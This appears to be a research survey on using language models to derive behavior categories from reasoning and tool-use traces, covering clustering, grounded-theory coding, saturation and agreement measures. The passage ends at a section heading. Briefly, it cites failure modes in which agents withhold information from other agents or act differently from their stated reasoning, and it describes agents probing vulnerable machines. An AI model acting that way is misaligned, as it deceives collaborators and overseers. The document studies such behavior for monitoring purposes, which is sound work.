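# Letting language models derive behavior categories from reasoning and tool-use traces

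## Traces, behavior categories and the two ways of choosing them

A trace is the recorded text of one run of a language model. It contains the model's written reasoning, its calls to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and the tools' output. Researchers study traces to learn how models approach problems and how training changes their approach. One trace can be tens of thousands of words long, and a single training run can produce tens of thousands of traces, so nobody reads them all. Instead, researchers usually sort pieces of the traces into behavior categories, such as "checks a result" or "gives up on a method", and count the pieces in each category.

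Researchers can choose behavior categories before reading any traces, often using terms from cognitive psychology, which gives a predefined taxonomy, or they can derive the categories from the traces, which gives an induced taxonomy. Since 2025, several research groups have used a language model to induce the taxonomy. The model reads the traces, proposes categories and writes their definitions. There is less agreement on how far to trust the resulting categories than on how to produce them.

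### What a trace contains

Suppose someone asks a model by what percentage the population of Harnby, an invented town, grew between 1990 and 2020. A model with a search tool and a code interpreter might produce a trace of six steps:

1. Plan: the model writes that it needs the two census figures and can then work out the growth.
2. Search: it sends the search tool the query "Harnby population 1990 2020", and the tool returns a table with 12,400 people for 1990 and 15,810 for 2020.
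3. Read the result: it writes that the town gained 3,410 people, "so about 22 percent".
4. Doubt: it writes, "Wait, that divides by the 2020 figure. I should divide by the 1990 figure."
5. Run code: it sends the interpreter the expression (15810 − 12400) / 12400, and the interpreter returns 0.275.
6. Answer: it gives 27.5 percent.

A model without tools would write only reasoning, and would need the census figures from the question or from memory. Tool use adds text that the model did not write. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, their framework for training models to use a code interpreter, represent a tool-use trace after *k* rounds as

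$$s_k = (r_1, c_1, o_1), (r_2, c_2, o_2), \dots, (r_k, c_k, o_k)$$

Here *r* is reasoning in ordinary language, *c* is code and *o* is the output of running it. The model *M* writes each new *r* and *c* from the question *Q* and the trace so far, $(r_k, c_k) = M(Q \oplus s_{k-1})$, where ⊕ joins texts end to end. The interpreter *I* then returns $o_k = I(c_k)$. Li and colleagues mask the outputs during training to keep the model from memorizing them. Anyone studying behavior has a similar reason to separate outputs from what the model writes. The table in step 2 explains step 3, but it is not the model's behavior. The surrounding software also shapes a trace. In the default ToRL setup, the system ran one piece of code per response and ignored later requests, so a trace with a single tool call is weak evidence of how many calls the model would have made without that limit.

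A category applies to a segment of a trace, which may be a sentence, a step, or a tool call together with its result. The segment size affects how behaviors are labeled. In step 4, the model finds an error in one sentence and changes the method in another. An analyst who divides the trace by sentence can label these separately, while one who divides it by step has to choose a single label for both.

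The analyst is often a language model too. The studied model is the one whose traces are being analyzed, and the analyst model is the one that proposes, names or applies the categories. The codebook is the written list of categories, with the definitions for applying them.

### Behavior that nobody specified

Much of the interest in counting behaviors comes from outcome-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, a reward scores each attempt, and an update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The outcome-based kind scores only how the attempt ended. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required tags, and the content of the reasoning counted for nothing. For each question the procedure sampled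 sixteen attempts and gave attempt *i*, with reward $R_i$, the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}$$

A positive score makes everything in the attempt more likely, including habits that the reward does not specify. On the Harnby question, an attempt that stopped after step 3 would answer 22 percent and earn no reward for accuracy, while one that continued to step 4 would earn the reward. Over thousands of questions, second looks like step 4 become more frequent. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its responses grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches.

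Something similar happens with tools. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes agents that learned to operate desktop and web software. They made about one tool call per turn at the start of reinforcement learning. During training, this number settled between 1.4 and 1.9, and their runs became 33 to 45 percent shorter. The researchers had not optimized for this. They attribute it to the fixed limit on steps in each task, because attempts that finished in time scored better than attempts that ran out of steps. The agents bundled predictable sequences, such as clicking File, then Export, then PDF, but kept actions separate when they had to see the outcome before continuing.

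Researchers who find such behavior want to know how common it is, when it appeared and whether it explains the gains. Word counts can partly answer these questions. For *DeepSeek-R1*, three experts listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to seven-fold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. Such words are surface markers, which often accompany a behavior but are not the behavior itself. The responses were also getting longer, and DeepSeek-AI doubled their maximum length at about step 8,200, so some of the rise may be due only to length.

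*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) gives a clearer example of a misleading count. It compares an agent before and after reinforcement learning. Tool errors per trace rose by 48 percent, from 5.9 to 8.8, but most of the increase came from the agent using its tools more. Tool responses per trace rose from 18.5 to 24.6, while the share of calls that failed rose only from 31.6 to 35.8 percent. The position of a behavior in a trace can also be informative. *ReTool* (2025) tracks how far into a response the code begins and finds that it begins earlier as training proceeds.

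### Four behaviors fixed in advance

Errors and tool calls are easy to count because software logs them, but strategies have to be defined before they can be counted. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) proposed four strategies that expert human problem solvers use, and other researchers have since reused them.

| Behavior | Definition | Typical wording | In the Harnby trace |
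|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Systematic checking of intermediate results | "Let's verify this result by..." | First sentence of step 4 |
| Backtracking | Explicit revision of an approach after an error | "This approach won't work because..." | Second sentence of step 4 |
| Subgoal setting | Breaking a problem into manageable steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." | Step 1 |
| Backward chaining | Working from the desired outcome back to the inputs | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." | Arguably step 1 again |

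Gandhi and colleagues drew up the list to explain why two small models of about the same size responded so differently to the same training. Both models played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 by (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 percent. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the analyst model, with the four definitions as its codebook. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in the behaviors, especially verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of any of them throughout.

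Having named the behaviors, the team could form a hypothesis about this coincidence and test it. They fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that displayed the behaviors, and after the same reinforcement learning, it matched Qwen. With examples that had empty reasoning or placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at roughly 30 to 35 percent. Examples that displayed the behaviors but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. This is strong evidence that the behaviors themselves mattered, at least for small models on a number game. The experiment required knowing beforehand which behaviors to include and which to leave out.

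A fixed list also lets one study build on another. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reuses the four behaviors in a classifier that assigns every step of a trace to exactly one class. Its instructions cover borderline cases, such as when a model discovers a failure and then changes course, where the check counts as verification and the change as backtracking. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) extends the list to six behaviors, including summarization, and counts each behavior at most once per response. A trace with ten separate checks therefore scores ten for verification in *Apriel-Reasoner* but one in *Critique-GRPO*, so the frequencies in the two studies are not comparable even though the definitions carry over.

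### What a fixed list misses

Steps 2 and 3 of the Harnby trace, the search and the reading of its result, match none of the four behaviors. The *Apriel-Reasoner* scheme has a class for forward reasoning and one called "other", defined as restating an earlier result without adding anything. A search call would have to go into one of these, so the counts would not distinguish it from ordinary algebra or repetition. The bundled clicks in *CUA-Gym* would have the same problem.

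Gandhi and colleagues call their list of four behaviors "not exhaustive", mention analogy-making as a possible addition, and say that they chose the four partly because they are easy to identify in text. One case in their own experiment is hard to fit to the definitions. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without writing any evaluation. The model must still be doing some checking, since it stops at the right answer, but its text contains little that a classifier for stated comparisons could detect. An analyst without a list might have named the new pattern, perhaps as "runs through candidates without comment".

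Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, warn that fixed lists bias an analysis toward the researchers' own theories and away from unexpected behavior. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *The CoT Encyclopedia*. Chen and colleagues give the example of text-only models that "visualize" a molecule by writing out its structural formula to examine its bonds. This behavior is common among chemistry students, but a list made with number games and proofs in mind has no category for it.

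A more ambitious argument for induction is based on how the model was trained. DeepSeek-AI skipped the usual stage of supervised examples because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns limit what a model will explore. If so, the most interesting behaviors this training produces are the ones least likely to appear on a list drawn from human psychology. There is little evidence for this so far. The behaviors that DeepSeek-AI reports, such as checking, reflecting and trying alternatives, are all familiar from people. But the word count covered only words that human experts had picked, so it could hardly have revealed unfamiliar behaviors.

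### Categories from the traces themselves

Social scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. Glaser (1965), in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, described how an analyst with a hypothesis to test would code all the relevant data before analyzing it, which is roughly like coding traces with a fixed list of behaviors. Two years later, Glaser and his fellow sociologist Anselm Strauss published *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*, the founding book of a method that instead derives categories from the interviews or field notes. The analyst collects, codes and compares data in the same period, so that early findings guide the later work.

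*I love being a midwife; it's who I am*, a study of why midwives stay in their profession, shows the routine in practice. The researchers did open coding by going through each interview line by line and giving every relevant incident a keyword or short phrase. They compared the codes with one another and grouped similar ones into categories. As each new interview came in, they compared its codes with the existing categories, which grounded theorists call constant comparison. After six interviews they were hearing nothing new and took this as saturation. They then chose further participants for variety, to confirm and fill out the theory.

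The same routine works for traces. An analyst might code step 4 of the Harnby trace as "notices wrong base year" and steps in two other traces as "spots a unit error" and "rereads the question after an odd result", then group the three codes into a category called "questions its own estimate". If a fourth trace yields "repeats the search in new words", the analyst has to decide whether that code belongs in the category, needs its own, or shows that the category was too broad. Lee and colleagues and Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*) have built systems in which analyst models do this kind of work.

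Saturation is the hardest of these terms to define. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) found four meanings in use. Glaser and Strauss considered a category saturated when more data no longer helped to develop its properties, which is a judgment about depth. A later, simpler meaning is that new codes or categories have stopped appearing. This meaning suits automation because a program can count additions, and it is the one used here. An induced taxonomy is saturated when further traces add almost no new categories. Saunders and colleagues also point out that saturation follows directly from the analyst's own coding decisions, so it cannot serve as an independent check on their quality. For example, an analyst model that sorts everything into "thinks", "acts" and "answers" will reach saturation after a handful of traces, even though those categories are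 uninformative.

An induction leaves two questions open. The first is whether its categories pick out strategies that nobody had listed or re-describe style, so that a model that often writes "Wait" gets its own category. The second is how stable the categories are, meaning the degree to which a repeated induction yields the same categories and puts the same segments in them. Stable categories can still be incorrect, in that they fail to describe what the studied model does. For example, an analyst model that mistakes every "Wait" for a change of strategy may do so on every run, which would make its taxonomy stable but wrong.

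## How a language model builds categories from traces

To derive categories from traces, a pipeline has to cut the traces into segments, describe the segments, group similar ones and name the groups, though the order can vary. An analyst model can describe the segments before a program groups the descriptions, or the program can group the raw segments first, so that the model only names the groups. The analyst model can also keep a codebook and revise it with each new batch of traces. The order affects how much of the result comes from the traces and how much from the analyst model.

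### Describe, then cluster

Lee and colleagues designed the CoT Encyclopedia to characterize whole responses, so each segment is an entire trace. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) They gave three reasoning models questions from three benchmarks covering graduate-level science, general knowledge and competition mathematics. They used GPT-4o as the analyst model.

In the first of five stages, GPT-4o reads a response and lists criteria that distinguish its strategy from other possible strategies. Each criterion $c_j$ has a name and two opposite patterns, $s_j^A$ and $s_j^B$, for example

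$$c_j = \text{Analytical Perspective} \Rightarrow \begin{cases} s_j^A = \text{Top-down} \\ s_j^B = \text{Bottom-up} \end{cases}$$

For a physics question about light in moving glass, GPT-4o proposed seven criteria, including "Solution Derivation (Analytic Derivation vs. Plug-and-Chug)". For the Harnby trace, it might propose "Error Handling (Immediate Correction vs. Final Review)". Across all the responses, it proposed 4,057 criteria, many of them near-duplicates.

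The second stage joins each criterion's name and patterns into one string and turns the string into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meaning lie close together:

$$\mathbf{e}_j = E(\text{concat}(c_j, s_j^A, s_j^B)) \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

The embedding model $E$, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, embeds GPT-4o's short descriptions rather than the traces. So two descriptions of the same behavior may end up far apart if GPT-4o words them differently, and descriptions of two different behaviors will coincide if it uses the same stock phrase for both.

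The third stage is clustering, which means grouping items by similarity without labels given in advance. Lee and colleagues use agglomerative clustering. Every criterion starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest clusters. Closeness here is cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$d(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j) = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_j \rVert}$$

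The algorithm would end with a single cluster if left alone, so Lee and colleagues used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, $k$. An item's silhouette is $(b_i - a_i)/\max(a_i, b_i)$, where $a_i$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b_i$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and well separated. This method gave six clusters, with about 676 criteria in each. A good silhouette means that the descriptions fall into six compact groups, but it is not evidence that the models have six dimensions of strategy.

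Each cluster then keeps only its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to all the others. The alternative would be the centroid, the average of the vectors, but an average corresponds to no text that anyone could read. The six medoids became the taxonomy:

- Analytical Perspective: top-down or bottom-up
- Scope of Approach: focused or broad
- Reasoning Type: inductive or deductive
- Idea Development: sequential or parallel
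- Verification Focus: data-driven or hypothesis-driven
- Clarification Approach: iterative or immediate

In the fourth stage, GPT-4o writes a rubric for each dimension, with a definition of both patterns, a few distinguishing characteristics and two short examples. The prompt contains only the criterion's name and its two patterns, without the traces or the hundreds of other criteria in the cluster. GPT-4o therefore defines a pattern such as "top-down" from its existing associations with the term, and it makes up the examples. This is a weakness in a method that is supposed to derive its categories from the data.

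The last stage applies the rubrics. For response $i$ and dimension $\ell$, GPT-4o decides which pattern fits better:

$$z_{i,\ell} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response fits } s_\ell^A \\ 0 & \text{if it fits } s_\ell^B \end{cases}$$

The result is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each response, from which GPT-4o also writes a short report. The six binary dimensions allow 64 profiles. A response that starts top-down, hits an error and rebuilds its argument from the bottom up still gets a single value for that dimension, because the prompt tells GPT-4o to decide which pattern dominates. The doubt in step 4 of the Harnby trace would at most make GPT-4o more likely to label the response "iterative".

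Lee and colleagues checked some of these choices by replacing the medoid with three other kinds of representative: the most frequent pattern, one from the densest part of the cluster, and one with a high silhouette score. Five of the six dimensions stayed the same. The sixth, Clarification Approach, became "computation style" under the silhouette rule and "clarity on steps" under the density rule. These names mean different things, so the cluster evidently contained several ideas, and its name depended on which member represented it.

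The choice of benchmark affected the dimensions more than the choice of studied model. Responses to an instruction-following benchmark produced a dimension for understanding the user, and two safety benchmarks produced dimensions such as Content Handling, which contrasts censorship with open discussion. Lee and colleagues also analyzed responses to the original three benchmarks from two Qwen models that had no special training for long reasoning, and five of the six dimension names reappeared. Decision Strategy replaced Clarification Approach, and Verification Focus kept its name but now contrasted principles with numerical checks.

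Lee and colleagues conclude that the benchmark influences the criteria more than the model's output does. This may be because similar tasks call for similar reasoning, but it would also happen if GPT-4o described almost any mathematical solution with the same few contrasts. Distinguishing these explanations would require running a second analyst model on the same responses.

### How merging can drift

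Agglomerative clustering also needs a rule for when two clusters, and not just two items, count as similar. Suppose that three sentences come from different versions of the Harnby trace:

- A: "Let me reread the table to confirm the 1990 figure."
- B: "That percentage looks odd, so let me reread the table."
- C: "That percentage looks odd, so I'll change the formula."

A and B share the rereading, B and C share the doubt, and A and C have little in common. Suppose the cosine similarities are 0.8 for A and B, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.3 for A and C, and the threshold for merging is 0.7.

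Under the loosest rule, a segment may join a cluster if it resembles any one member. A and B merge first. C then joins because its similarity to B is 0.8, even though its similarity to A is only 0.3. This is semantic drift, in which each segment resembles the next but the first and last don't belong together. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so after three such links the two ends can be more than 90 degrees apart, which makes their similarity negative. With thousands of segments, a chain nearly always exists between any two, so the loose rule can produce one enormous category with no theme.

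The strictest rule requires every pair in a cluster to reach the threshold. A and B merge, but C stays out because its similarity to A is 0.3, below the threshold of 0.7. Using the average similarity gives the same result here, since C's average similarity to A and B is (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55.

However, this strictness can let a meaningless difference of one hundredth in similarity decide which behavior the taxonomy contains. B is equally close to A and C but can now join only one of them. If another embedding model gives B and C a similarity of 0.81, they merge first, and the category is about doubting the percentage. If it gives A and B the 0.81 instead, the category is about rereading the table.

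Medoids make drift harder to notice. In the chained cluster, B's average similarity to the other members is 0.8, while A and C each average 0.55. B is therefore the medoid, but it is also the one sentence that makes the cluster look coherent. Anyone looking for drift has to read the members farthest from the medoid.

### Cluster, then name

Having a language model describe every trace is slow and expensive, and Dar (2026) argues in *Taxi* that it becomes prohibitive for companies whose agents produce millions of steps. Taxi is a system for analyzing such logs. Its simplest pipeline reverses the order of the CoT Encyclopedia. It embeds the text of every step, clusters the embeddings, and then has a language model name the clusters.

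The clustering method is typically k-means. The analyst picks a number of clusters $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centers, assigns every step to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its steps, and repeats the last two operations until little changes. It is looking for clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$ with centers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that make the total squared distance small:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

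The language model then reads a small sample of steps from near each cluster's center and writes a label for the cluster. Because it labels each cluster without seeing the others, it can give two clusters almost the same name. Steps near the center are also the least likely to show that a cluster mixes different behaviors. New steps join the cluster with the nearest center.

This is crude but can be useful. Dar describes a cluster of steps in which a search had returned nothing. The cause was a faulty tool that reported no match for valid search patterns. No single run had looked broken, because the agents tried something else and often finished the task anyway. The fault was noticeable only from the number of near-identical failures.

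Assigning a step to the category with the nearest center is one of several ways to classify it. Dar compares these methods by cost and coverage. They could classify the same words differently, for example in step 4 of the Harnby trace, where the model writes "Wait" and corrects its base year.

| How a step gets its category | Likely treatment of step 4 | Cost per step | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
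| Proximity to a cluster center | Joins other steps about percentages or census figures | Low, paid once | Every step |
| Text pattern | Matches any pattern that includes "Wait" | None | Partial |
| Definition, applied by a decision model | Fits "corrects an error in its own method" | Medium, paid again after an edit | Every step |
| Definition, applied by a generative language model | Same as above | High, paid again after an edit | Every step |

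A decision model takes a text and a question with fixed answers and returns one of those answers with a probability, instead of writing a reply. Dar still considers Taxi's use of these models experimental.

Text patterns work better than one might expect because much of what agents produce follows templates. A pattern can find every call to a given tool or every instance of a standard error message. Patterns are less reliable at identifying what a sentence means. Dar notes that a pattern for "input is sanitized" also matches a sentence saying that a certain function prevents only one kind of attack. A step that matches no pattern stays unassigned, which is arguably better than assigning steps by proximity, since k-means puts every step in some cluster however poorly it fits.

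The method of assigning steps to categories can also change what the categories are about. Dar applied Taxi to 87,140 steps from runs in which four models reviewed 2,737 warnings from a code-scanning tool and decided which were real security flaws. A taxonomy built from text patterns had 29 categories and separated steps by behavior, such as looking for protections in the code, tracing where data flows, or recovering from an error. A second taxonomy used text patterns to divide steps by tool at the top level and k-means to divide them further. Its 36 categories separated steps by subject, such as database queries, redirects, and front-end libraries.

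The subject categories showed where the models go wrong, but little about their strategies. All four models judged front-end and network warnings correctly only about a quarter of the time, but were nearly always right about code they had identified as third-party or not in production. The categories formed around subjects because an embedding reflects everything in a step's text, and in most steps more of the text is about the subject than the behavior.

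The CoT Encyclopedia keeps subject matter out of its categories by embedding descriptions of strategy instead of the responses themselves. In a later experiment, Dar did so by masking file names, paths and programming languages before a decision model looked for mistakes, and by adding guidance never to sort by type of vulnerability, repository or language. The decision model scored 11,760 steps, and the 594 highest-scoring ones yielded 28 categories of mistake. One family of categories covered agents that drew a conclusion from a failed or empty search, a behavior that occurs across subjects. Getting categories like these took a good deal of instruction.

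Taxi also has a more careful pipeline, in which a coding agent checks and revises each clustering. The agent reads samples from the center and edge of each cluster, along with the cluster's most distinctive words. It splits clusters that mix themes and merges duplicates, treating a cosine similarity of 0.9 between two centers as a sign that the clusters may be one theme. It names all the clusters together at the end so that the names contrast. Reading samples from the edge is the right remedy for drift, since A and C from the earlier example would both appear there. Dar considers this pipeline much more precise than plain k-means, though most of the faults that Taxi's users found in practice came from the plain version. The agent also decides what counts as a mixture without a score to guide it, so the language model regains much of the influence that clustering had removed.

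### Label every step, then merge the labels

Two other systems don't use embeddings. In both, the analyst model chooses a label for each step, and a person or an automated process then reduces the labels to a workable list.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) learns a map of an agent's behavior from short symbols, because an algorithm cannot find recurring patterns in raw commands that never repeat exactly. The agents tested deliberately vulnerable computers. Each segment is an action and the output it produced. The analyst model reads the segments from all 20 runs on one machine and proposes categories for actions and for outputs. It then gets its list back and merges categories with similar meanings. In a third pass, it labels every segment in each run from the shortened list, with one label for the action and one for the output.

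The traces are now strings of symbols. An algorithm called Alergia combines points that tend to continue in similar ways, producing a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability on every transition. On one machine, agents that had just discovered a usable permission used it at once in 30 percent of cases and otherwise kept exploring. The diagram can show this only because the labels distinguish outputs that reveal something usable from outputs that reveal something merely new. If the merging pass had combined those two labels, the decision point would have disappeared from the diagram, and no later step could have recovered it.

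Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to produce the traces and to label them. This is convenient, but the labels may reflect the same blind spots as the traces. If the model underestimates an output's importance while working, it may do so again when it labels the trace.

In the other system, people merged the labels. In *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a model's reasoning once it had done enough checking, so they needed to know what each step was doing. They split traces on mathematics problems into 6,897 steps at a fixed text delimiter and asked GPT-4o-mini to suggest labels. It produced 162 labels for one studied model and 179 for the other. The researchers inspected the labels and merged those that seemed to mean the same thing, ending with 13 types such as Problem Re-statement, Formula Substitution,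 Exploration, Verification and Self-Talk.

Merging by hand is easy to inspect, and some of the decisions look odd. The label "Confirmation" went into Verification for one studied model and into Self-Talk for the other. GPT-4o-mini may have used the label for real checks in one model's traces and for remarks like "okay, good" in the other's, which could justify the split. But the split leaves the boundary between the two types unclear, and Verification is one of the types that Belkhiter and colleagues rely on most for deciding when to stop.

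They also measured how consistently models apply the finished list, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labelers beyond what chance would produce, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labelers. GPT-4o-mini labeled 1,000 steps five times, with a kappa of 0.78 between its own runs. Its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o, 0.46 with Llama-3.3-70B and 0.39 with Mixtral-8x22B. At a kappa of 0.39, two researchers applying the same 13 types with different models could report quite different counts from the same traces.

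Belkhiter and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that larger models label better. But the two models that agree best both come from OpenAI, so their agreement may reflect shared tendencies. All of these numbers also measure agreement in applying a finished list. A second round of free labeling and hand merging could have produced a different list, even if agreement in applying the first one was high.

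### A codebook revised in rounds

The designs described so far do the grouping more or less once. Lu and colleagues built AutoTraceGT to add the continual revision used in grounded theory. It divides the work among four language-model agents, each with its own instructions.

The first agent does open coding. It reads one trace at a time, in chunks of 50 messages, and carries a short memo from each chunk to the next to keep track of what came before. It chooses where each episode of behavior begins and ends. For each episode it writes a code of two to five words, the step numbers, a verbatim quotation as evidence, and a memo on what was uncertain. Steps 3 and 4 of the Harnby trace might become one episode with the code "catches own calculation error". The segmentation is therefore part of the result, whereas Step-Tagging segmented traces by a fixed rule.

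After 30 traces, a second agent does axial coding, which means looking for structure among the codes. It groups them into categories, each with a definition and a list of the codes that support it, and notes whether the category occurs in successful runs, failed runs or both. It also records relations between categories, for example that one tends to lead to another. The agent puts codes that fit nowhere on a separate list so that it doesn't have to force them into a category.

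The third agent manages the codebook. It compares each newly proposed category with the existing ones, then adds it, merges it into an existing one, splits a category, or flags a case that needs attention. It is instructed to merge whenever there is a compatible match. This is the constant comparison of grounded theory. Every action goes into a log with its reason, so anyone can later read why a category looks the way it does.

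The loop ends when additions become rare. In their description of the algorithm, Lu and colleagues count the additions in each round. In the settings they report, the criterion is the share of additions among the manager's actions:

$$r_t = \frac{\text{additions in round } t}{\text{all actions in round } t}, \qquad \text{stop when } r_{t-1} < 0.2 \text{ and } r_t < 0.2$$

If 2 of a round's 12 actions are additions, their share is 0.17 and the round passes. Two such rounds in a row end the analysis, even though the codebook is still gaining two categories per round. "Saturated" is therefore a looser standard here than in the study of midwives. Most runs did better than the rule required. Over 12 runs on traces from SWE-agent, a software-engineering agent, the median share in the final round was 0.056 and the highest was 0.167. With a threshold of 0.1, one of the analyst models would have needed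 seven more batches on average.

Additions become rare even when the manager's prompt does not favor merging. Lu and colleagues tested this on the SWE-agent traces with a prompt that gave addition and merging equal weight. The average share of additions hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.129, and the run still met the stopping rule. The codebook was larger, however, with 26 categories instead of 20. The analyst model seems to affect the size even more. When Lu and colleagues used Gemini-3-Flash on the same traces, the median codebook had only 11 categories.

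Merging in rounds can also make categories drift, much as chained clustering does. One category from the SWE-agent traces, "edit application errors", began with 9 supporting codes and covered edits that the system rejected or that immediately broke the program. By the tenth version of the codebook, it had 84 supporting codes, after ten merges and two extensions of its definition.

Most of the merges in the log look reasonable, such as the one for syntax-breaking edits. But in the fourth version, the manager merged "misdirected-or-speculative-editing" into that category because such edits lead to the same kind of failure. Somebody trying to improve the agent would want to distinguish a poor decision, such as editing on a hunch, from a slip, such as getting the indentation wrong. Once the definition has widened to include speculative edits, the next proposal only needs to resemble the wider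 definition to be merged.

The log shows such cases, and the split action could repair them, but no split occurred in the recorded history of this category. Taxi's experimental method for building categories with a decision model checks for the problem more directly. After each batch, the decision model answers questions about all the categories so far: whether a category's description fits its members, whether a category contains more than one behavior, whether two categories overlap, and whether the leftover steps share a behavior that no category covers. A language model writes new text only where the answers show that a change is needed.

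AutoTraceGT's fourth agent does theoretical coding. It reads the finished codebook and the log, picks one core category, and writes an account of how the other categories relate to it. It no longer sees any traces at this stage, so mistakes from the earlier stages carry over into its account. For a set of failed household tasks in a simulated home, the core category was "feedback-decoupled control", meaning the agent doing the tasks kept acting without taking in the results of its actions.

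AutoTraceGT differs from the human procedure in sampling and price. Grounded theorists choose their next interview based on what they have found so far, whereas AutoTraceGT by default draws its next traces at random. When Lu and colleagues chose traces based on the codebook instead, this left fewer rare categories, but the system took longer to stop, and no sampling method was consistently best. A complete codebook made with GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91, because the system stops after a few batches. Dar's worry about scale still applies to anyone who wants every trace read. Open coding of the software-engineering traces with GPT-5-mini cost two-thirds of a cent per trace, and at that rate a million traces would cost about $6,700.

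### Where the analyst model's expectations enter

A language model's training data includes a great deal of psychology and many examples of how people usually talk about reasoning. If prompted to label the "cognitive function" of each segment, the model would probably use terms like planning, monitoring and evaluation, which would bring back the predefined taxonomy without anyone choosing it. The same problem could arise in the systems described here even with less leading prompts.

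The CoT Encyclopedia uses a prompt that requests pairs of contrasting patterns and gives "Step-by-step vs. Outcome-first" and "Concrete vs. Abstract" as examples. The six final dimensions are all contrasts of this kind. This format excludes some behaviors. Visualizing a molecule in text, for example, has no natural opposite, so it is hard to state as a contrast. A criterion that only a few chemistry responses inspired is also unlikely to become the medoid of a cluster with several hundred members. Inductive versus deductive and top-down versus bottom-up are textbook distinctions that GPT-4o could have listed without reading any responses. They may still describe real differences between models, but their presence among the final dimensions is weak evidence that they came from the traces.

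ATLAS uses a label format that assumes an output's usefulness matters to the agent. Every output label must state a value and a target, as in EXPLOITABLE_FILE, so the analyst model judges how useful each output was before anyone has checked whether usefulness drives the agent. Step-Tagging sets no format and requests only "reasoning-type labels", but the most frequent replies were still familiar ones, such as verification and substitution.

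Plain k-means brings in the analyst model latest, since the groups are formed before it reads anything. But the groups depend on how the embedding model measures similarity, and on Dar's traces that measure reflected subject more than behavior. The design with the least steering tends to find topics, but the instructions that turn topics into behaviors also steer the analyst model by defining what a behavior is. Some researchers avoid part of the problem by clustering the studied model's internal activations instead of its text. Chen and colleagues have the analyst model compare the traces of two models, so that it has to find a difference and not just write a description.

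Lu and colleagues try hardest to keep prior knowledge out. In their prompt for open coding, they ban terms such as "hallucination" and "context window", and instruct the model to rewrite any code that it could have written before reading the log. The six dimensions of the CoT Encyclopedia would probably fail that test. But the prompt also contains worked examples, and one of the example codes is "persists without adjusting strategy". The core category for traces from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, was "persistent repetition without adaptation", which closely resembles that example.

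The similarity could be a coincidence, since agents often fail by getting stuck in a loop and all the GAIA traces in that set were failures. The prompt for the last stage also includes an instruction to explain why runs fail, which makes a core category about failure almost inevitable.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the wording of the open-coding prompt matters. On the household tasks, they compared the original prompt with a shorter rewrite and with a rephrased version that had different worked examples. Every run produced 16 to 20 categories. Codebooks from different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, the same as codebooks from one prompt that received the traces in a different order. Codebooks from different datasets averaged 0.78. The categories are therefore unlikely to simply repeat the prompt's examples. However, all three prompts were versions of the same instruction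 and went to the same analyst model, so the test would not have detected a bias that the model has on any such request.

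## Comparison with human judgments and hand-made categories

Researchers can check an induced taxonomy against categories that people made by reading similar traces. If experts reach much the same categories by hand, the analyst model probably did not make them up. Categories the experts lack are harder to interpret, because they could be discoveries, finer divisions of familiar categories, or mistakes. Most comparisons so far concern failures, which people have cataloged in some detail.

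### Hand-made lists of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which later researchers use as a reference list of failures in systems where several language-model agents share a task. Six expert annotators worked on traces from seven such systems. For the conference version, the team analyzed 150 traces closely and identified 14 failure modes, with a kappa of 0.88 between annotators. The modes fall into three groups: faults in system design, breakdowns between agents, and failures to check the result. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool for multi-agent systems, names several of the modes, including withholding information from another agent and a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its behavior.

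People also derived MAST from traces, using grounded theory. It becomes a predefined taxonomy when someone applies it to a new system. Comparing a list like this with a model's codebook therefore means comparing two sets of categories derived from traces, and a mismatch could come from errors in either set.

### How much of an expert list AutoTraceGT recovers

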